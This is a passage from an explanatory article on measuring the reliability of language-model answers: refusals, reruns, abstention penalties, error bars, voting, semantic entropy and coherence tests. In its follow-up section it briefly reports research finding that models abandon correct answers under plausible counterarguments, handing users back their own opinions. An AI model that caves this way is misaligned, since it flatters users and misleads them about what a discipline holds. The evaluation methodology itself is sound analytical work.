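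| gpt-oss-20b | 43% | 90% | 39% | 96% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 100% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Qwen3-30B | 84% | 63% | 53% | 69% |

DeepSeek scores eight points higher than Mistral when only usable lists are counted, but the missing lists could reverse that order because Mistral's 85 percent falls within DeepSeek's range. Qwen would rank behind Mistral whatever its missing lists contained.

The failure rate depended on the request. Averaged over the models, validity was 98 percent for the top 5 physicists and about 50 percent for the twins of a politician. Factual accuracy was 95 percent for the first request and 68 percent for the second. A model that declines the strange requests therefore raises its average factual accuracy, because its worst lists are left out. Espín-Noboa and Méndez found that models with explicit reasoning had higher factual accuracy but lower validity than the others. Some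 of the difference in accuracy may come from which requests the models answered rather than what they knew.

The Macron request also exposes a weakness in the validity measure. Macron has no record in physics, so the right reply is that no physicist fits. The benchmark treats that reply as a failure and sends the request again, while a neat list of names passes.

A name can belong to a real person who doesn't fit the request. When the request was for early-career physicists, 73 percent of the names matched a real author, but only 15 percent met the test of a publishing career of ten years or less. (A later section looks at whether models favour famous scholars.) The matching can wrongly accept a name because any physicist in the records with that name counts as a match, and it can wrongly reject a real physicist who first published after 2020.

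The refusal rates are the least reliable figures. Llama 3.3 70B has a refusal rate of 91 percent and a validity of 100 percent, which can't both be right. If every request produced a usable list within three attempts, at most two attempts in three, or 67 percent, were refusals. In general, a validity of v allows a refusal rate of at most 1 − v/3, and the rates for three other models also exceed this limit. The likely cause is the method, which flagged possible refusals by searching for 39 terms, including "because", a word a model can easily use while explaining a usable list. One published example of a refusal is a passage of reasoning in which the model considers approximating the answer.

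### Temperature, constraints and web search

Espín-Noboa and Méndez then changed three things that an ordinary user can control. They tried seven temperatures from 0 to 2. They added conditions to the top-100 request, such as equal numbers of men and women, only women, or only scientists with fewer than 1,000 citations. They also turned on web search for the two Gemini models.

| Measure | Higher temperature | Constrained prompt | Web search (Gemini only) |
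|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Fell, sometimes abruptly | Fell modestly | Fell on most requests |
| Refusal | Rose for most models | Rose | Rose for Gemini 2.5 Pro on nonsensical requests |
| Duplication | Stayed low for most models | Fell slightly | Stayed near zero |
| Consistency | Fell | Fell modestly | Fell on most requests |
| Factual accuracy | Fell for most models | Fell for several constraints | Stayed the same or rose slightly |

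The best temperature was 0 for some models and 1.5 for Mistral Medium 3, so a single setting for all 22 would have penalised some of them. Validity stayed high for the Llama 3 models up to a temperature of 1 and then dropped sharply, while for Gemma 3 12B it stayed high throughout.

Among the constraints, factual accuracy was lowest for requests limited to women, to Black scientists or to scientists with few citations. Some models declined to select people by race, calling such requests unethical. These refusals reflect the model's rules rather than its knowledge of physics, which is another reason to report refusals separately.

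*Whose Name Comes Up?* claims in its abstract that web search improves technical quality in general. Its detailed results support this only for factual accuracy, where the gains were modest. Web search also made users more likely to get no usable list.

Validity here also depends on formatting. The prompt required a list in JSON, a format that programs can read, and the researchers excluded malformed lists even when they could recover the names. This keeps the evaluator's repairs from making a model look better than it is, but a person reading the same reply in a chat window might have found it usable.

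### What silent reruns hide

Many testing programs automatically resend a request until they get a usable answer. If a model gives a usable answer half the time, a program that makes up to three attempts will get one 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³). The published failure rate is then 12.5 percent, although a user who asks once will get an unusable answer half the time.

The success rate for a single attempt is hard to work out afterwards. For gpt-oss-20b, 43 percent of requests succeeded within three attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the first-attempt rate was about 17 percent. If some requests always worked and the rest never did, it was 43 percent. The true rate is somewhere between the two, and finding it would require a record of every attempt.

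Reruns can also misrepresent how a model usually responds. Suppose a model declines a contested question in seven runs out of ten and answers yes in the other three. A program that reruns the question and keeps the first usable answer will almost always record a yes if it tries often enough. The reader then sees a firm yes and doesn't learn that the model usually declined to answer.

### When "I don't know" is the right answer

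"I don't know" is a fair answer when a model is asked what dark matter is made of. On a textbook question it is a failure, though less harmful than a wrong answer. Evaluators therefore need to separate an honest "I don't know" from both wrong answers and broken output.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, did part of this with 26 models that are now far out of date. They asked 3,000 questions that Wikipedia could answer. Another 3,000 had no answer that a model could know, such as how many gold medals a country had won at the 2028 Olympics. They sorted the replies into correct, wrong and uninformative, and divided the uninformative ones into three groups:

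- "Repetition" covered replies that echoed the same string over and over.
- "None" covered empty replies and those that merely repeated the question.
- "Unsure" covered replies in which the model said that it did not know.

On the unanswerable questions, models without the later tuning stage often gave misleading answers, especially about numbers and dates. Their uninformative replies were often repetitive or empty, while tuned models could express uncertainty. All three kinds of reply counted equally in a model's favour, so a model that repeated one word got the same credit as one that expressed uncertainty.

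For the answerable questions, Zheng and colleagues proposed the net correct rate, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. It can reverse a ranking based on correct answers alone. LLaMA 1 13B gave more correct answers than Gemma-Instruct 7B, but its net rate was lower because its wrong rate was 33.5 percentage points higher.

Suppose the 20 unusable answers in the earlier example were all "I don't know". The model has 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy on all questions is 60 percent and its net correct rate is 40 percent. If the evaluator then forces it to guess on those 20 questions and it gets 5 right, its accuracy rises to 65 percent, but its net correct rate falls to 65 − 35 = 30 percent. A test scored by accuracy alone rewards guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero.

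An evaluator can choose the penalty for wrong answers to suit the use. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention earns nothing, a model with probability p of being right gains on average from answering when p − k(1 − p) is above zero, or equivalently when p is above k ÷ (1 + k). With no penalty, it should always guess. With a penalty of 1, as in the net correct rate, it should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 3, it should answer only when its probability of being right is above 75 percent. Stating the penalty in the prompt is fairer, since a model can't adjust to a rule it hasn't been given.

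Letting a model abstain can also hide what it knows. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, let models answer "unsure" and then blocked the words for it, forcing each model to give another answer. On questions about common entries in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, LLaMA 3 70B went from 11.2 to 23.0 percent correct. Other models gained much less. LLaMA 2 70B rose from 16.0 to 18.3 percent, and it didn't improve at all on questions about well-known films. These figures count only right answers. Blocking "unsure" also turns some honest abstentions into wrong answers, which a reader without an answer key can't tell from the new right ones.

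Examples in the prompt have a similar effect. When Zheng and colleagues added two examples of "unsure" replies, the models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. The cleanest solution is to ask each question twice, once allowing the model to abstain and once requiring an answer. The first version shows what the model will assert, and the second shows whether its guesses are better than chance.

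Forced answers mislead most when the question is about experts' opinions, because experts also abstain, as economists on survey panels do. In the earlier example, 45 percent of a discipline reject a claim, 30 percent are unsure and 25 percent accept it. If an evaluator removes the "unsure" option, the other two shares become 64 and 36 percent. A view held by less than half the discipline then looks like a clear majority, and a model that reports 64 percent matches the answer key but misdescribes the discipline. The model should have the same answer options as the experts, including "unsure".

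### What to disclose

Researchers rarely report how many answers they could not use. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) examined 29 papers on language models that decide which studies belong in a literature review. Only three gave the rate of empty or invalid output.

In one of the better-documented papers, by Syriani and colleagues, ChatGPT initially returned errors for 1.7 to 2.0 percent of the articles in three datasets. The researchers reran all of these articles successfully. Madeyski and colleagues found the errors only in the accompanying data files. Connection errors at that rate can hardly have changed the results, but someone who read only the paper couldn't have known that.

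They ask authors in their checklist to state the rate of null or invalid output, its suspected cause and the rule for handling it. The rate has its own column in their model results table. They also ask for full counts of right and wrong decisions, so that a reader who prefers another rule can recalculate the score.

The right rule for counting an unusable answer depends on what would happen to the item in practice. In literature screening, a paper that the model can't classify goes to a human reviewer, so Madeyski and colleagues count it as one the model let through. Delgado-Chaves and colleagues had instead dropped such papers. One model in their study, Llama3-Athene 70B, left 5 of 4,501 papers unclassified. The counts for another model on the same papers show that all five were irrelevant. Counting them as let through would raise the number of irrelevant papers that passed from 82 to 87,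 and lower the share of passed papers that were relevant from 36 to 35 percent. This change is tiny, but it would be larger for a model that failed on half its items.

For questions about a discipline, a useful report would also include:

1. the number of questions, the number of planned runs and the number of attempts actually made
2. the count of each kind of unusable answer, by model and by type of question
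3. abstentions, separately for settled and unsettled questions
4. accuracy on usable answers and on all questions, with the lower and upper bounds

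## Repeating the same question

Usable answers can still change from one run to the next. Suppose someone asks a model ten times whether most economists oppose rent control and gets seven yeses and three noes. The split estimates how likely this model is to give each answer to this wording. It doesn't mean that 70 percent of economists oppose rent control, because all ten answers came from one model rather than from ten economists.

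More runs give a better estimate of how much the model's answers vary, but they can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. A model that learned a wrong date from a widely copied web page may give that date in all of a hundred runs.

Answers vary much more for some questions than for others. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) put the same 44 questions about one scientific paper to a DeepSeek model eight times, each time in a new conversation, and scored how similar the answers were, with 1 for identical texts. The question about the publication reference scored 0.92. Questions about the paper's data and sources averaged 0.75, but the average for all 44 questions was 0.66, because the model was less consistent about why the researchers had made their choices. An evaluator who checks consistency only on names and dates will probably overestimate it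 for questions that require interpretation.

Language models' data analyses also vary when repeated. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) ran each of 48 combinations of model, prompt and temperature ten times on one realistic task. Even at temperature zero, some estimates led to different conclusions about the same research question.

### How much extra runs improve a score

A test score is uncertain for two reasons. The model might answer the same questions differently next time, and the evaluator might have picked other questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. With Q questions and R runs of each,

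variance of the average score = B ÷ Q + W ÷ (Q × R)

B is the between-question variance, which is large when the model scores much higher on some questions than on others. W is the within-question variance, which is large when the model's score on a single question changes from run to run. The standard error is the square root of the total, and the usual 95 percent margin is about twice the standard error.

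Suppose B is 0.12 and W is 0.04. If each answer is either right or wrong, B and W add up to accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so these values would fit a model that is right 80 percent of the time.

| Questions | Runs of each | Answers to pay for | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.013 |

Running each question ten times costs ten times as much as running it once and reduces the standard error by only half a percentage point. Spending the same money on 900 new questions reduces the error by two thirds. Even a million runs of the original 100 questions would leave the standard error at about 0.035, because extra runs don't affect the first term.

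Repetition helps more when the model's answers to the same question often vary between runs. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across the questions, which makes W twice as large as B. Two runs then cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds.

The formula assumes that the questions are a sample from a larger supply, but sometimes they aren't. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, therefore separates two kinds of accuracy. According to ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy concerns one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy concerns the broader population of similar questions. An evaluator who asks about all 190 pairs of 20 disciplines, and cares about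 no others, needs only benchmark accuracy. The first term of the formula then disappears, and the standard error falls with the square root of the number of runs. In the example with 100 questions, it would be 0.020 for one run and 0.006 for ten.

Published margins of error often cover only the variation between runs, even when the reader wants to know how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. Wang (2025) criticises this practice in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Blackwell and colleagues' interval has the same limitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93 percent in both of its first two runs on their 100 compass questions, so its interval had a width of zero. But on another 100 such questions, the score could easily have been 5 points higher or lower.

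Another error is to treat related questions as independent. Ten questions about the same article provide less evidence than ten about different articles, because a model that misunderstands the article may get them all wrong. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test a third of the correct size.

Extra runs help much more when an evaluator is comparing two models on the same questions. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the between-question variance cancels out when the evaluator compares them question by question. Wang calculates the effect for models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, a gap must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs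 lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain may differ for questions about opinion.

### Taking a majority vote

Instead of averaging the scores, an evaluator can take the answer that most runs give. Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and each run starts a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The majority of five runs is right if at least three of them are, which has the probability

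10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 70 percent, the terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, and the majority is right 84 percent of the time. If p is 40 percent, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and the majority is right 32 percent of the time. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not that answer is right.

With more than two options, the right answer can win with fewer than half the votes. If each run has a 40 percent chance of giving the right answer and a 20 percent chance of giving each of three wrong ones, the right answer wins a five-run vote about 51 percent of the time, with ties broken at random.

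These calculations apply to a single question. A model with an average accuracy of 70 percent will not usually reach 84 percent by voting, because its accuracy varies from question to question. Suppose it averages 70 percent on a set of yes-or-no questions because it is always right on half of them and right 40 percent of the time on each of the others. Voting leaves the first half at 100 percent but lowers the second half to 32 percent, so the overall score falls to 66 percent.

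### Grouping answers by meaning

Votes are easy to count when the answers are "yes" and "no". Free text has to be sorted first, since two runs can express the same view in different words. Semantic entropy is a measure of spread that sorts the answers by meaning and then calculates

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all groups)

where p is the share of answers in a group. It is zero when every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread more evenly over more meanings.

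Suppose a model is asked ten times which discipline is closest to information science. Three runs answer "computer science", two "computing", one "the study of computation", two "library science" and two "librarianship". Counted as five different texts, these answers have an entropy of 2.25 bits. Grouped by meaning, six answers refer to computer science and four to library science, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. The answers vary between two disciplines, and the rest of the variation is in wording.

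Another language model often sorts the answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. This rule can be too strict. In the Feynman experiment, the birthplace "Queens, New York" implies "New York City", but not the reverse, so the rule would separate them even though they don't conflict. Ratings of 6 and 7 out of 10 would also count as different answers despite being close, so the standard deviation is a better measure for ratings.

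High entropy isn't always a bad sign either. A model that names a different leading physicist in each run may be right every time.

The most serious weakness is that a wrong answer repeated in every run has an entropy of zero. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are. They asked several open models general-knowledge questions and recorded how much each model's repeated answers agreed. They called a wrong answer a "delusion" if its agreement was higher than the model's average agreement on questions it had answered correctly.

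On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 28.8 percent of the time, and consistent errors made up 5.8 percent of all its answers. The larger Llama 3.3 70B was wrong only 17.4 percent of the time, but consistent errors made up 9.2 percent of all its answers, so a reader who filtered out inconsistent answers would have missed more than half of its mistakes. Larger models don't always make more consistent errors. On another test, Natural Questions, they fell from 19.4 percent of answers for Qwen2.5 7B to 10.7 percent for the 72B version. All of these models are now old.

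Xu and colleagues also found that a model asked to reconsider such an answer usually repeated it. Giving the model documents to consult, or having several models debate, looked more promising, but neither removed the problem.

### Seven hundred business hypotheses

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked ChatGPT about research findings in marketing and business. They took 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles published in nine journals since 2021. For each hypothesis, they submitted the same prompt ten times, asking whether it was true or false, and scored the answers against the article's results. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, both free versions according to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*.

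| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76.5% | 80% |
| Right answers on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| Hypotheses right in all ten runs | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses wrong in all ten runs | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Hypotheses with mixed answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |

In 2025, only 13.2 percent of the hypotheses had a mix of right and wrong answers. Cicek and colleagues emphasise inconsistency and point out that even then more than a quarter of the hypotheses had at least one wrong answer, but about half of those were consistently wrong, with ten wrong answers out of ten. A majority vote could therefore have helped very little. Even if it had corrected every hypothesis with at least four right answers, accuracy would have risen only from 80 to 82.1 percent.

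They also correct the scores for guessing. Random guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right, so a score of 80 percent becomes (80 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 60 percent. Washington State University reports about 60 percent for both years, but the same formula gives 53 percent for 2024.

This correction is too generous because a coin toss is the wrong comparison. The article doesn't give the share of hypotheses that the studies supported, but its figures imply that the share was at least 76 percent. If it had been lower, GPT-5 mini couldn't have reached 80 percent overall, even by being right about every supported hypothesis. Someone who answered "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 76 percent, about the same as GPT-3.5. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, takes this imbalance into account. For GPT-5 mini it is at most about 0.23, compared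 with the 0.60 that Cicek and colleagues report.

The low score on unsupported hypotheses is thus the most informative result in the study. GPT-5 mini called about five out of six of them true. Cicek and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT tends to confirm whatever statement it receives. It may also have learned that published hypotheses are usually supported, which is a sensible guess when nothing else is known. Either way, an answer of "true" was weak evidence that a hypothesis had been supported. The result also suggests that the models had not memorised the articles' findings, even though the articles were free to read online.

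The imbalance makes another finding hard to interpret. The average number of right answers out of ten was 9.3 for hypotheses about mediation (one thing affects another through a third), 8.2 for simple effects and 7.4 for moderation (the size of an effect depends on something else). Cicek and colleagues take this to show that the model struggles with conditional reasoning. But a model that nearly always answers "true" will score best on whichever type the studies support most often, and the article doesn't report how often they supported each type.

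The ten runs added little precision to the overall score. Answers varied between runs on only 13.2 percent of hypotheses, so W can be at most about 0.035. Repetition therefore lowered the standard error from 1.5 points to 1.3 at best. The true standard error is probably larger, because the average article supplied nearly six related hypotheses. Repetition was still useful because a single run could not have distinguished constant errors from occasional ones.

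GPT-5 mini was a small model even in 2025, so its 80 percent is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Washington State University reports that Cicek got comparable results from other AI tools, but gives no figures. The nearest evidence on a newer model comes from a different task, reanalysing published studies. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse each study five times. The majority conclusion matched the original in 80 percent of studies, but the average effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24 percent. Most of the five runs can therefore support a study's claim even when their estimates differ considerably from the published one.

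### Consistent lists of the wrong genes

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026), a gene-ranking study, shows an even larger gap between consistency and accuracy. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics comparing gene activity in lung tumours and nearby lymph nodes, and asked them to select genes using only that table. DESeq2, a standard statistical program, had produced the table, so Riasat could derive the reference answers from it by fixed rules. Each model ran each task ten times at temperature zero.

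The scores below measure each list's overlap with the reference list, using the same formula as for the lists of physicists. A score of 1 means the two lists are identical.

| Task | Reference list | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes that pass the strict cutoff | No genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Genes between the strict and relaxed cutoffs | 35 genes | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
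| The 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes | 20 genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

All three models were almost perfectly consistent. On the last task, each model's list of 20 genes was identical in all ten runs, but ChatGPT's list shared only five genes with the reference list. Identical lists are likely at temperature zero, so the nine repeat runs added little information.

The last task is weaker evidence than it looks because the prompt asked for a ranking by both effect size and statistical strength, but Riasat ranked the reference list by statistical strength alone. ChatGPT may have lost points for following the instructions, and Gemini may have got its perfect score by ignoring effect size.

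The relaxed-cutoff task doesn't have this problem, because a gene either falls between the two cutoffs or it doesn't. Riasat also reports how far one list contained the other. Based on the two measures together, ChatGPT seems to have listed about 46 genes, of which 26 belonged there. Gemini's scores fit a list of all 127 borderline genes, including the 92 that should have been left out. A spreadsheet filter would have got this right, but each model repeatedly gave the same wrong list.

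Riasat interprets Claude's first zero as a failure to find the significant genes, but there were none to find, so Claude must have listed genes that did not qualify. In another task, it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. It also gave the same list whether the prompt asked for balanced evidence or mainly for large effects, though that change should alter the ranking. The table may not have reached the model intact. An evaluator who sees zeros on every task should check what the model received before judging its ability.

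### Repeating the question over several weeks

Ten runs on one afternoon don't show whether the answer will be the same next month. Thomas, Romasanta and Priego (2026), in *Jagged competencies*, submitted the same prompts about the same body of data to three models over fifteen weeks. They found that the models differed significantly in reliability and consistency, but could behave deterministically and reliably under specific, well-defined constraints. They advise researchers to establish these limits for each task instead of assuming that a model is reliable in general.

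Two of the models in *Jagged competencies* were ChatGPT and Mistral. One published version of the abstract names the third as Claude and another names it as Llama, so readers would need to check the article itself before citing the study as evidence about either.

Answers can change when a company updates the model or the software around it. They can also differ between suppliers of the same model. Blackwell and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The average scores were 83.3 and 84.0 percent, a small difference but larger than chance would usually produce.

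To notice such changes, an evaluator can rerun a fixed set of questions about once a week. With 100 questions, one run of each and a W of 0.04, the difference between two weeks has a standard error of about 2.8 points. A drop of 2 points is therefore not unusual, but a drop of 8 points suggests that something has changed.

### How many runs to make, and when to stop

A few runs are enough to show that a model's answers to a single question are badly split, but showing that they aren't takes many runs. If all R runs give the same answer, other answers could still have a combined probability of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/R), at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

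| Identical answers in a row | Other answers may still have a probability of up to |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Estimates from split answers are just as imprecise. If a model answers yes in seven of ten runs, its estimated probability of answering yes is 70 percent, give or take about 28 points. Ten runs are a reasonable start for an ordinary question, and thirty or more make sense only if the exact split matters.

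For a test with many questions, two runs of each are enough to plan the rest. W, the variance between runs of the same question, is half the share of questions on which one run is right and the other wrong. If that happens on 8 of 100 questions, W is 0.04. If accuracy is 80 percent, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which leaves 0.12 for B, the variance between questions.

Wang warns against the common shortcut of running the whole test a few times and looking only at how much the total scores differ. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from this shortcut had about 500 times the variance of one calculated from the individual questions. The totals can also agree by luck, since two runs that both score 93 out of 100 may have missed different questions.

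The best number of runs then depends on costs. For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when

R = √((W ÷ B) × (cost of a new question ÷ cost of a run))

If an expert charges $30 to write and check a question, and a run costs 10 cents, the cost ratio is 300. With the values above, R is √(300 ÷ 3) = 10. If the questions already exist and cost nothing extra, it is best to run each question once and spend the whole budget on using more questions.

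Blackwell and colleagues suggest adding runs until the score is stable enough. After each full run of the test, they calculate a 95 percent prediction interval for the average of an equal number of future runs:

average score ± t × s × √(2 ÷ n)

Here n is the number of runs so far, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a standard statistical factor that shrinks as n grows. The runs stop when the interval is narrower than one percentage point. At default settings, GPT-4o needed 21 runs on the test with 100 questions but 3 on another with 5,760. The rule can stop too early, because two runs with the same score produce an interval of zero. Requiring at least five runs makes this less likely.

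Blackwell and colleagues recommend temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and they rarely needed more than three runs at these settings. For questions about a discipline, Miller's warning against lowering the temperature seems better. On true-or-false questions with evenly spread difficulty, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 eliminates the variance between runs (W) but triples the variance between questions (B), from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce B. Temperature zero is reasonable if the model will also run at zero in use.

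Evaluators should choose the stopping rule before the first run. Someone who keeps going until the expected answer takes the lead will often get it by luck. But a five-run vote can safely stop as soon as one answer has three votes, because the remaining runs can't change the winner. For a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 70 percent of the time, stopping early takes 3.9 runs on average instead of five. The evaluator should then report only the winner, since a vote that stopped at 3–0 might have ended at 3–2.

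## Rewording the question to test coherence

Repeating a question word for word shows how much chance affects the answer, but not how much the wording does. A model might reply yes in all ten runs of "Do most economists oppose rent control?" and no in all ten runs of "Are most economists against rent control?" Each set of answers would be consistent, but at least one would be wrong because the two questions mean the same thing.

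| Test | First question | Second question | Coherent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Do most economists oppose rent control? | Are most economists against rent control? | Same answer |
| Negation | True or false: most economists oppose rent control | True or false: it is not the case that most economists oppose rent control | Opposite answers |
| Reversed options | Is geography closer to (A) geology or (B) sociology? | Is geography closer to (A) sociology or (B) geology? | Same discipline, different letter |
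| Follow-up | Has any experiment shown what dark matter is made of? | So do physicists know which particle it is? | Same answer |
| Shares | What share of economists oppose rent control? | What shares support it or are unsure? | A total of 100 percent |
| Ranking | Is physics more mathematical than economics, and economics more than sociology? | Is sociology more mathematical than physics? | No, if both first answers were yes |

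The evaluator has to make sure that a new wording really keeps the meaning. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, checked 657 rewordings by hand and removed three that had subtly changed the question. In one pair, the first version asked whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the second asked whether this was the government's responsibility. Someone could sensibly answer yes to the first and no to the second. Questions about disciplines contain similar traps. An economist who is unsure about rent control does not support it, but doesn't oppose it either. (Renaming a discipline can also change the question, as a later section shows.)

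It helps to include some rewordings that should change the answer, such as replacing "oppose" with "support", because a model that answers yes to everything passes every paraphrase test. GPT-5 mini, which judged about five in six of Cicek and colleagues' unsupported hypotheses to be true, might have done well on paraphrases but badly on negations.

### Paraphrases

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, the strongest of them GPT-4.1, on several paraphrases of each question from two factual and two mathematical tests. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers kept only those that passed two automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. People who read about 1,250 pairs of wordings agreed with the checks 92 to 98 percent of the time. The models ran with randomness turned off.

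Average scores usually moved by less than five points, but many individual answers changed. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-4.1 got 38.3 percent right in the original wording and 38.4 percent when Faghih and colleagues scored each question by its most common verdict across all wordings. But for 13.9 percent of the questions, that verdict differed from the original one. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt, which doesn't affect the score, and the rest were gains and losses that nearly cancelled out.

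Faghih and colleagues also measured the share of questions that a model got right in every wording and the share it got right in at least one. The second share was sometimes 30 percentage points above ordinary accuracy, which they took as a sign that the model has knowledge it can't reliably retrieve. Some of that gap may be luck, because every extra wording is another chance to guess. If a model has an independent 80 percent chance of being right on each of five wordings, it gets all five right only 33 percent of the time and at least one right 99.97 percent of the time. Both shares depend on the number of wordings, so a report should state that number.

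*Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a program trained to find paraphrases that make models fail, and even the stronger models failed on some of them. A search like this proves that weak points exist, but doesn't show how often users run into them. To learn that, an evaluator could ask a student, a journalist and a specialist to write the question in their own words.

### Negations and reversed options

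Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, turned questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" into "What is not the capital of Spain?" Models that had answered the original correctly often gave the same answer again. Claude Sonnet 5 did this about 40 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 52 percent, and the worst of the eight models 71 percent. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

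These questions are so strange that a person might take "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a typing error, so the rates may overstate how often models miss a negation in an ordinary sentence. A true-or-false statement is a fairer test if the second version is the exact negation of the first. "Most economists support rent control" and "most economists oppose rent control" are not exact negations, because both can be false if enough economists are unsure.

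If a model gives probabilities, its probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far two models' totals were from 1. The error was 0.064 for Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, it was 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers took them from the scores of its first token. Qwen's error was more than twice as large with the second method, so it's important to report how the probabilities were obtained.

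Option order is easier to test. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) moves the right answer through every position, which takes four versions of a question with four options. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options on questions from the American law school admission test changed between 0.5 and 6.2 percent of leading models' answers, and 25 to 30 percent of small models' answers. It attributes the small models' changes to chance, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

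Repeating identical requests can separate the effect of order from chance. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Jev compared pairs of statements from political science studies. When the researchers resubmitted identical requests, 1.4 percent of the winners changed. When they reversed the order, 8.8 percent changed in one study and 8.5 percent in another, so most of these changes came from the order. Jev favored the second statement in the first study but had almost no overall preference for either position in the other. An evaluator therefore can't correct for order by subtracting a fixed amount, and should ask in both orders and average the results. Order had little effect on the final scores, which had a correlation of 0.982 between the two orders.

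### Follow-up questions

Asking the reworded question in the same conversation is an easy test, since the model can read its earlier answer and match it. Asking it in a new conversation is a stricter test.

The same conversation is still useful for testing whether an answer survives pressure. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that models that had answered correctly were more likely to give in to a plausible argument for a wrong answer on moral disputes, security studies and professional law than on mathematics. This is worrying for anyone who asks about a discipline, because a user who argues with a chatbot about a contested question may soon get their own opinion back.

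Earlier conversation can also change a model's answers, even when it contains no argument about the question. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives an extreme case. In a fresh conversation, Gemma 3 27B correctly answered 77.8 percent of a set of questions about chakras, which some spiritual traditions regard as centres of energy in the body. After a conversation about chakras, it got none right. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99 to 95 percent, so an evaluator who checked only general knowledge would have missed the problem.

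### Shares and rankings

Numerical answers have to obey arithmetic. Suppose a model estimates that 90 percent of microeconomists and 70 percent of macroeconomists oppose rent control, and that each group makes up half of the discipline. The overall share must then be

0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 70 = 80 percent

If the model gives a figure above 60 percent for each of two groups but 60 percent for the two combined, at least one of its figures is wrong. Whatever the sizes of the groups, an average can't be lower than both of its parts.

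This rule is the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models against it and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold between them. Persistent incoherence was specific to certain items, was unrelated to the length of the model's reasoning, and was a sign that the model's estimates were wrong. An evaluator without an answer key can therefore use the test to decide which answers to check first.

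A model's probabilities can also add up to too much. When *Beyond Calibration* split a question into three exclusive possibilities and asked about each separately, Jev's probabilities exceeded the correct total by 0.14. Dividing each probability by their sum makes them add up to 1, but this hides the incoherence, and the new figures may be no more accurate.

No ranking can fit a model's comparisons if they are circular, as when it rates physics as more mathematical than economics, economics as more mathematical than sociology, and sociology as more mathematical than physics. Twenty disciplines contain 1,140 groups of three to check. Tossing a coin for each comparison would make about a quarter of these groups circular, so a few circular groups are not a serious problem.

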